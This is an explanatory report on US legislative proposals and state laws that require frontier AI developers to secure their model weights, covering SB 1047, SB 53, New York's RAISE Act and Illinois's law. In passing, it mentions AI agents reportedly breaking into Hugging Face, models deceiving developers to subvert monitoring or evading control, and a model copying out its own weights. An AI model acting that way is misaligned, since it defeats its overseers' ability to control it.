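# Legislative proposals to mandate security standards for frontier AI developers

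## What would a security law for AI developers protect, and what kinds of duty can it impose?

Since 2023, members of Congress and of several state legislatures have proposed laws on how AI developers must protect their "frontier" models from theft and tampering. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and Congress has put narrower provisions into its annual defense act. The proposals range from official advice that a company may ignore to rules that would let the government stop a model's release, and most of them focus on protecting the model's weights.

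### What the weights are

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and the finished file holds what the model has learned. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the first state law on frontier models, defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. New York and Illinois later adopted this definition word for word.

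Someone who copies the file containing a model's weights gets the model without the expense of developing it. Producing weights takes enormous computing power, huge datasets and many algorithmic improvements. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and hardware to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent for about 750 words. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights themselves. These prices are from 2024, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one matters more than the exact figures.

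The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do either when the model runs on someone else's machine, and it cannot recall the file. RAND counted one certain and one arguable case in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly, pointing to Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

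Some developers choose to publish their weights, and after that, as RAND noted, guarding any particular copy has no value. This is why the three state laws cover only "unreleased" weights. A model's weights can be unreleased even if millions of people use it, because they send their questions to the developer's servers and never receive the file. California's law does not define "unreleased", and elsewhere it uses "release date" for the day a developer first offers a model, so a company could conceivably argue that the duty lapses at launch. That reading would exclude most commercial models, and the legislature seems unlikely to have meant it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, avoids the problem by using the word "nonpublic" instead.

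### Other assets, and who might attack them

The techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper are also worth stealing, as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines this know-how. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas someone who steals the know-how can build many models, but only if they already have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

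Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. A weight file can run to terabytes and sit on a few well-defended servers, and most staff never need to read all of it. An important idea may fit into a few sentences, and it is found in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A law that covers only weights therefore omits the asset that is harder to defend, which may also be worth more to a rival with its own resources.

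Some federal texts reach further. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, covers source code, weights, methods and training data in AI systems that the Defense Department acquires. Someone with internal access who can alter training code or data may be able to plant a hidden flaw without stealing anything, which is why many of these texts mention tampering or sabotage alongside theft.

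Drafters differ on which attackers they expect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill about the National Security Agency (NSA), targets threats from foreign states and "other highly resourced actors", which would include a rich criminal group but not an ordinary one. The bill lists cyberattacks, insiders, the exploitation of public interfaces, and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. California's wording is broader and vaguer. It requires a developer to describe how it secures weights against "internal or external parties", whatever their resources. Insiders deserve the emphasis because the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about know-how rated human spying and staff lapses as highly feasible routes even for weak attackers.

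In 2026 lawmakers also began to address the developer's own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Older state laws already partly covered this problem by requiring large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. It is unclear whether an agent that copies its own weights would count as an "internal party" under the weights clause, since a "party" in law is normally a person or an organization.

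### A ladder of duties

Two laws that mention "cybersecurity practices to secure model weights" can require very different things. The table lists the possible duties from weakest to strongest, with an invented clause to illustrate each.

| Duty | Invented clause | Who decides how much protection is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Government guidance | "The agency shall publish advice on securing model weights." | The developer, who may ignore the advice |
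| Disclosure | "A developer shall publish a description of how it secures its weights." | The developer |
| Following one's own framework | "A developer shall comply with the security plan it has published." | The developer, when it writes the plan |
| Reasonable protection | "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent the theft of its weights." | A court or agency, often after something has gone wrong |
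| A regulator's standard | "A developer shall meet the security requirements that the agency issues." | The agency, in advance |
| Permission | "No developer may train or release a covered model until the agency approves its security." | The agency, case by case |

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The section imposes a duty only on the NSA.

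California combined disclosure with a duty to follow one's own framework. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it secures its model weights. The duty to comply turns the company's promises into legal obligations. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, from a large developer that breaks its own framework. One drawback is that a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

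A law that imposes a duty of reasonable protection lets a regulator or judge, rather than the developer, decide what security is adequate, without defining it in advance. US senators were debating a similar duty in September 2026. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Such a duty can adapt as attacks change, but a developer may not learn what "reasonable" means until a regulator or judge decides that its security falls short.

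Section 1513 is the clearest enacted example of a government-set standard, though it applies only to companies with Defense Department contracts. The department must write security requirements into its purchasing rules, and the strictest must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. The FRONTIER Act is between this and the California approach, because a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks but each developer would still write its own.

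No enacted measure covered here requires a developer to wait for approval. Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, but this is weaker than a permit requirement because the developer may go ahead unless the government acts. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would not have required a license either, but developers would have needed cybersecurity protections in place before they started training, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounted in *California's SB 53*.

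Much of the political argument is over how strict a duty the law should impose. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They argued that when openness is voluntary, the companies decide how much to disclose.

### Six questions to ask of any measure

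The rung on the ladder does not settle how much a law will do. Six questions bring out the rest:

1. Who is covered?
2. Which assets must they protect?
3. What level of protection must they reach?
4. Who sets that level?
5. Who checks it?
6. What follows a breach?

Whether a law covers a developer usually depends first on computing power. In the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Performing that many operations would take 10,000 chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models exceed this fixed threshold today, but that analysts project about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

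A second test, of company size, keeps the list of developers short. California reserves its framework duty for "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York first measured size by computing and then switched to California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster explained in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The FRONTIER Act would look at both income and spending over the preceding 36 months:

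| Measure | Category | Size test |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |

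The choice of test matters for a company that has raised billions from investors but sold little. It could train a model well worth stealing without state law requiring it to have a security framework. The federal bill would cover the company once its sales over three years passed $50 million.

The tests also leave out companies that hold a model's weights but did not train it. Under New York's law, firms that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud provider may therefore store a frontier model's weights without the state requiring it to describe how it secures them. Section 1513, by contrast, expressly covers contractors that store or host AI systems.

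The state laws require developers to describe their security practices but set no minimum level of protection. A more exact law could use RAND's five-level scale, which grades security by the strength of the attacker it can withstand.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These are compliance audits, which check whether a developer did what the law and its own framework require, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to undergo an adequacy assessment, which evaluates whether the framework itself is good enough.

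"Breach" is also ambiguous. It can mean a company's failure to meet its legal duty, which usually leads to a civil penalty even without an intrusion, or it can mean the intrusion itself, which can happen to a company that did everything the law asked. The common legal response to an actual incident is a duty to report it, but bills from 2026 go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). A House bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

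### How a bill becomes law, and why most have not

Most of the federal texts have no legal force. A proposal may begin as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment but which has no formal standing in Congress. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act this way in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A bill is *introduced* when a member files it and the chamber sends it to a committee. One member can introduce a bill alone, so introduction is little evidence of support. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act was introduced on June 11, 2025, and sent to the House intelligence committee.

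A committee that approves a bill *reports* it to the full chamber, which may then *pass* it. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. The bill is *enacted* if the president signs it, if the veto deadline expires while Congress is in session, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. The process is similar in the states, where bills go to the governor, though New York's governor can also negotiate amendments at signing. Most bills never leave committee. Bills that have not been enacted when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 die, and a member must reintroduce them before the next Congress can consider them.

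The Future of Privacy Forum observed that Congress has enacted few of the many AI bills introduced. The security measures that do become law tend to pass as part of the annual defense authorization act. A stand-alone bill in June 2025 would have required the NSA to write a "playbook" against AI theft. That December, Section 6601 of the defense act gave the agency a shorter instruction on the same subject.

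Even after a law is enacted, developers may not have to do anything for some time. Section 1513 binds contractors only once the Defense Department has written the rules, and Illinois's law, enacted in July 2026, does not require the first audits until 2028.

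## Why did the first binding state duties not become law?

The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill with stronger security duties than their state's current law contains. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after lawmakers promised to rewrite it. Neither governor gave the security duties as a reason for the veto or the rewrite.

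### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill was less strict than the federal licensing some US senators had proposed for advanced AI the year before. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, unlike the later state laws.

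The bill would have required developers, before training began, to "implement reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. These could include encryption, locks on the server room, and rules on which staff may handle the weights. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with great expertise and resources who combines methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. Security specialists mostly use the term for hacking groups that work for governments.

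As with any duty of reasonable protection, a court would have ultimately decided whether a developer had met it, and the bill did not require developers to be able to defeat a foreign intelligence service. Developers had to consider industry best practices and federal guidance, but if the whole industry guarded its weights poorly, a company could have argued that its own poor security was reasonable.

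Other clauses gave the duty more force. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with all these duties. Because the bill itself required reasonable security, the auditor would have had to check more than whether the company followed its own plan. A developer would also have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if someone stole its weights in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have needed the ability to shut down training and every copy of the model under their control, though this would not have helped after a theft.

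The attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction even if no harm had occurred, so the state could have acted on weak security before anyone exploited it.

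### Who objected, and to what

The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, records closer final votes of 48–16 in the Assembly on August 28 and 30–9 in the Senate the next day. Opposition grew even though lawmakers had softened the bill over the summer. In June the Assembly committee had wanted to require developers, starting in 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill kept the audits but dropped both the certificate and a proposed state division to oversee developers.

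The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. They feared that catastrophic threats from AI could arrive before governments were ready. The committee's staff added that the bill required little more than developers already claimed to be doing.

The committee quoted one opponent, the California Chamber of Commerce, as saying that the shutdown duty and liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from publishing their models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, made a similar point in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) and added that the science of AI safety was too immature to legislate on. OpenAI (2024) argued that national security was the federal government's responsibility. According to *OpenAI says California AI safety bill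 will slow innovation* (Silicon Republic, 2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision of the bill.

Of the firms and groups that wrote these letters, only the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) mentioned the security duty. It listed the duty among obligations it called expensive and burdensome, especially for startups. The firm did not estimate what the protections would cost or explain why a company training a $100 million model could not afford them. It argued at greater length that other parts of the bill would weaken security. It wrote that a shutdown mechanism could be open to hackers, like a backdoor in encryption, and warned that competitors or criminals could use public-records requests to obtain confidential details from safety reports. The final bill addressed the disclosure concern by exempting the protocols and audit reports from the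 public-records law.

Proposals by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, would have made the security duty hard to enforce, though the company never criticized the duty itself. In July 2024 it asked lawmakers to make companies publish a safety and security plan, but said the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it" (Anthropic, 2024). The state could have acted before harm occurred only if a company had no plan, broke its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that followed a weak security plan would mostly have been safe from state action until a disaster.

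Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. When it first applied its own safety policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities. The argument is good for tests of dangerous capabilities, which were new in 2024, but weaker for security, where companies and governments have decades of experience. However, protecting a huge file that many servers must read at once is a newer problem.

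Lawmakers partly accommodated Anthropic by restricting penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, but they kept the injunctions and the audits. In August Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and that it was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not mention the cybersecurity duty. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California might well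 have to act without Congress.

These objections do little to weaken the case for securing weights. Training cost is a fairly good guide to which models are worth stealing, because a thief avoids that cost. Where the developer deploys a model also matters little, since a thief will put it to other uses. Newsom's point about small models does apply to security, because a cheap model that could help someone build a biological weapon would also need guarding, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. But that is a reason to extend the duty to such models, and the veto removed the duty altogether.

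The security duty seems to have failed because it was in the same bill as provisions on liability, shutdown and release that many people opposed. Nobody tested whether it could have passed alone.

### How an expert report steered California toward disclosure

After the veto, the governor asked a group of academics to advise on how to regulate frontier models. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared on June 17, 2025, and favored a "trust but verify" approach. According to a law firm's summary, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025), the report recommended that lawmakers put public transparency first and listed cybersecurity practices among the things developers should disclose. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to have security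 measures in place.

This fit the governor's complaint about missing evidence, since disclosure is one way to collect it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took the same approach. A press release from the California State Senate described it as turning companies' voluntary commitments, including those on security, into law. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill that September, citing the expert group and the lessons of SB 1047. But Anthropic had warned in its letter to the governor a year earlier that with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It had also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes.

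The expert report does not explain everything that SB 53 left out. It made the case for disclosure, but it also described third-party risk assessments as essential, and an early draft of SB 53 required outside audits. The San Francisco Public Press found that late amendments removed the audits, cut the fines and relaxed the reporting duties after technology lobbyists complained.

### What New York passed in June 2025

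New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, five days before the California report came out. The votes were 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Each developer needed a written "safety and security protocol", part of which had to "describe reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". If implemented, these protections had to reduce the risk that someone, including a sophisticated actor, would gain access to a model or misuse it and cause critical harm.

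This clause is worded as a requirement to describe protections, but those protections had to be reasonable and to reduce the risk "appropriately", so a plan with weak security would not have met the definition. The developer also had to "implement" the protocol before deploying a model, which a company might have argued meant only adopting the document. SB 1047 had prevented that argument by separately requiring developers to carry out the protocol as written, but New York's text had no such clause.

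Another duty in the New York bill could have covered weak security. Developers had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and critical harm included harm made possible by a developer's "storage" of a model. A developer was responsible for what an outsider did with a model only if several conditions were met, including that better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Together, these clauses probably did require real protection, but a court would have had to infer that duty from several provisions, whereas SB 1047 stated it in one sentence.

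New York's duty also started later, before deployment rather than before training, even though a model's weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends. The first Senate version of the bill, printed in March 2025, would have required a developer to have a protocol with cybersecurity protections before training its first large model. Lawmakers cut that clause before passage.

They also cut an annual outside audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm DWT, still lists an independent audit among the act's duties, but the passed text contains none. Fines changed from a share of the developer's computing costs to fixed limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The new limits were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million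 on computing.

The strictest clause remained. It would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the developer had followed its own protocol perfectly.

### Hochul's bargain

Hochul used the New York governor's power to negotiate changes to a bill at signing, known as chapter amendments, to try to replace the RAISE Act completely. In early December 2025, Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cited two unnamed people who had seen the proposal and reported that Hochul wanted to strike the whole text and substitute that of California's SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) soon confirmed the main point from the document itself.

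Industry had been asking for changes for months. Lobbyists for AI companies and the wider tech sector urged Hochul to drop the deployment ban, according to Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025). Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress wanted a veto, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York that year. A political fund whose donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman ran an advertisement attacking the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

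It is unclear whether this pressure changed Hochul's mind. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the political fund had scared her, while her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on decisions. Her campaign also received money from the bill's supporters, through a fundraiser hosted by Bores that brought in about $250,000. The proposal even went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had sought, as its representatives had reportedly preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. The evidence for where the California text came from is firmer, because Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, confirmed to the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on it. One argument for using it was consistency, which Tech:NYC (2025) praised on the day of the signing because companies would face fewer conflicting state rules.

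The sponsors won some concessions. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and would have to describe their safety measures in "detail". The deal also created a new state office for AI and raised the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million, from the $1 million Hochul had proposed for all violations. But it left out the deployment ban and the test based on computing costs.

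The rules on stolen weights also became weaker. The June text required developers to report a theft if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The San Francisco Public Press overstated this duty by calling it unconditional, but it did apply even if nobody had been hurt. Under the replacement, as in California, developers generally have to report a theft only once it has led to death or injury. Gounardes's spokesperson said the sponsors had wanted to close this loophole because they considered the theft itself enough of a warning sign.

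Hochul signed the June text on December 19, 2025, so its duties did become law in a narrow sense. They were due to take effect 90 days later unless lawmakers replaced them. The legislature then passed the agreed amendments, and the rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What the states lost and kept

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Laws that California and New York ended up with |
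|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Reasonable protections in place before training | A protocol describing reasonable protections, implemented before deployment | A published framework describing how the developer secures unreleased weights, which it must follow |
| Attackers named | Advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors | Sophisticated actors | Internal or external parties |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop every copy the developer controls | No duty | No duty |
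| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty | No duty |
| Stolen weights | Report within 72 hours if the theft raises the risk of critical harm | Report within 72 hours if the theft raises the risk of critical harm | Report generally only after death or injury, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
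| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million in California; $1 million, then $3 million in New York |
| Size test | Over $100 million in computing for the model | Over $100 million in computing for all frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |

The later laws reuse much of SB 1047's vocabulary, including its definition of a model weight and its threshold of 10^26 operations, both almost unchanged. The most important loss for security was the word "reasonable", which would have let a court rule that a developer's protections were too weak even if they matched the developer's own plan.

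## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois now require on security?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly identical security clauses. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer. None of the laws sets a minimum for those practices. They differ in how the state learns whether a company follows its framework, and in when the duties begin. California's duties already apply, New York's start on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's security clause starts a year later.

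### California: a plan that the company must follow

The final version of SB 53 passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires the developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten topics, including weight security. The weight security clause does not mention any particular safeguard, such as encryption. Another topic is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so a company could bind itself to an existing security standard by adopting it in the framework, but SB 53 does not require it to.

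SB 53 also requires the developer to implement its framework and comply with it, so a company that describes strong controls and never installs them violates the law. If the law required only publication, the company would violate it only if the description was misleading. Suppose a company commits in its framework to having two employees approve any copying of the weights. If it lets one engineer copy them alone, the attorney general can seek a penalty even if nobody has stolen anything. A commitment to "appropriate access controls" would be much harder to enforce.

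The statute also does not prevent a company from weakening the security commitments in its framework. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it can make the change before telling the public.

A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban covers blog posts and statements to legislators as well as the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

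The public will probably see less of the security section than of any other part of a framework, because a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full list of defenses would help an attacker. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the complete version for five years. SB 53 does not require it to send that version to the state, so the attorney general would presumably have to demand it in an investigation. New York's final law does not give that state's attorney general a right to see the unredacted plan, although the 2025 text would have, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

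Because California does not inspect developers, it depends heavily on employees to reveal a broken promise. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards model weights probably qualifies, since a theft of weights can be such an incident. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, and they do not have to show that the violation was dangerous. Keeping a weak promise is not a violation, however, so an employee who reports the weakness is protected only if it amounts to a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

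An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. New York's law has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on general employment law.

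The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the law sets penalties only for large developers. It also does not expressly allow the attorney general to seek a court order requiring a developer to fix its security.

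### When does a theft of weights count as an incident?

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. Accessing, modifying or removing a model's weights without authorization counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the definition excludes most thefts of weights.

If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in March and the developer finds out in April, none of the three laws requires the developer to report the theft. If someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital in October and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. California requires a report within 15 days of the developer discovering the incident. New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But the developer may never connect the attack to the theft, because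 it cannot see what a stolen copy does on someone else's computers.

Each state also requires developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this emergency rule does not close the gap, because a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, however dangerous the stolen model is.

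There are three other kinds of critical safety incident:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model itself must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
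- A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior do not count.

An ordinary theft fits none of these categories, because a spy who copies the weights has not made the model do anything, even if the weights are worth several billion dollars. The last category requires no injury, which leads to an odd result. If a model deceived its developer and copied out its own weights, the developer might have to report it within days, but the developer could stay silent about a spy who took the same file.

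The whistleblower chapter of California's act uses a broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition affects only which employees the act protects, and it is debatable whether copying a file causes a "loss" when the owner still has the original.

California is unlikely to fix its definition of a critical safety incident through its regular reviews. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not this one. The public will also learn little from the reports that companies do file. They are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, will publish only anonymized and combined information, beginning in 2027.

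### New York: more detail and a new office

New York's amendments to the RAISE Act became law in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's security clause but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. A statement that a company uses industry-standard security might satisfy California's law but would be hard to call detailed, although the New York law does not define the term.

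The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office will receive incident reports and summaries of the catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their models. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. In California, developers can choose any reasonable schedule and only have to inform the state. New York's attorney general remains responsible for suing developers that violate their frameworks.

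A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its contacts and its major owners. The developer must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The filing requirement resembles a license, but the law does not require the office to approve a developer's security or expressly allow the office to reject a developer whose security is poor. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of costs.

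Two of the office's powers bear on whether it could write security rules. The law authorizes it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency". The law's examples of these requirements include reporting what happened after an incident and sending frameworks to the office.

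A rule defining "in detail" would probably be safe from challenge. The office could require each developer to state which attackers its defenses are meant to stop, or which of RAND's security levels it has reached. It could also plausibly require developers to send it their full frameworks, which would restore some of the access that the 2025 text gave the attorney general.

A rule requiring developers to report every theft of weights would be more open to challenge. The law allows additional reporting requirements, but developers could object that the legislature had already decided which thefts they must report, and had just replaced a broader definition with a narrower one.

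The office would have the most trouble defending a rule that set a minimum level of protection. The statute requires developers to describe their security and follow their own description, but it sets no level of protection for a rule to "implement". The legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency", and the power to add requirements covers only reporting and publication. New York's courts have also struck down rules in which an agency made policy that belonged to the legislature, the best-known example being a state council's restrictions on indoor smoking in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987).

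However, the law's findings mention the need for "due care" in developing models, and the office could argue that a framework with negligible security does not meet the law's definition of a framework, because it does not "mitigate" catastrophic risk. That might support a rule against empty frameworks, but hardly a detailed technical standard. The department has experience with binding cybersecurity rules, which it has imposed on banks and insurers since 2017, but its authority for those rules comes from other statutes. The office can probably make developers disclose much more about their security, but it would probably need a new law to make them improve it.

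### Illinois: an auditor, but no standard to audit against

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* date the signing to July 6, while Latham & Watkins dates it to July 7. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the text that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirements for incident reports and disclosure statements begin in 2027, but the framework and its security clause don't begin until January 1, 2028.

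The delay may matter little, because large developers will already have frameworks for California and New York. Crowell & Moring noted that the three laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

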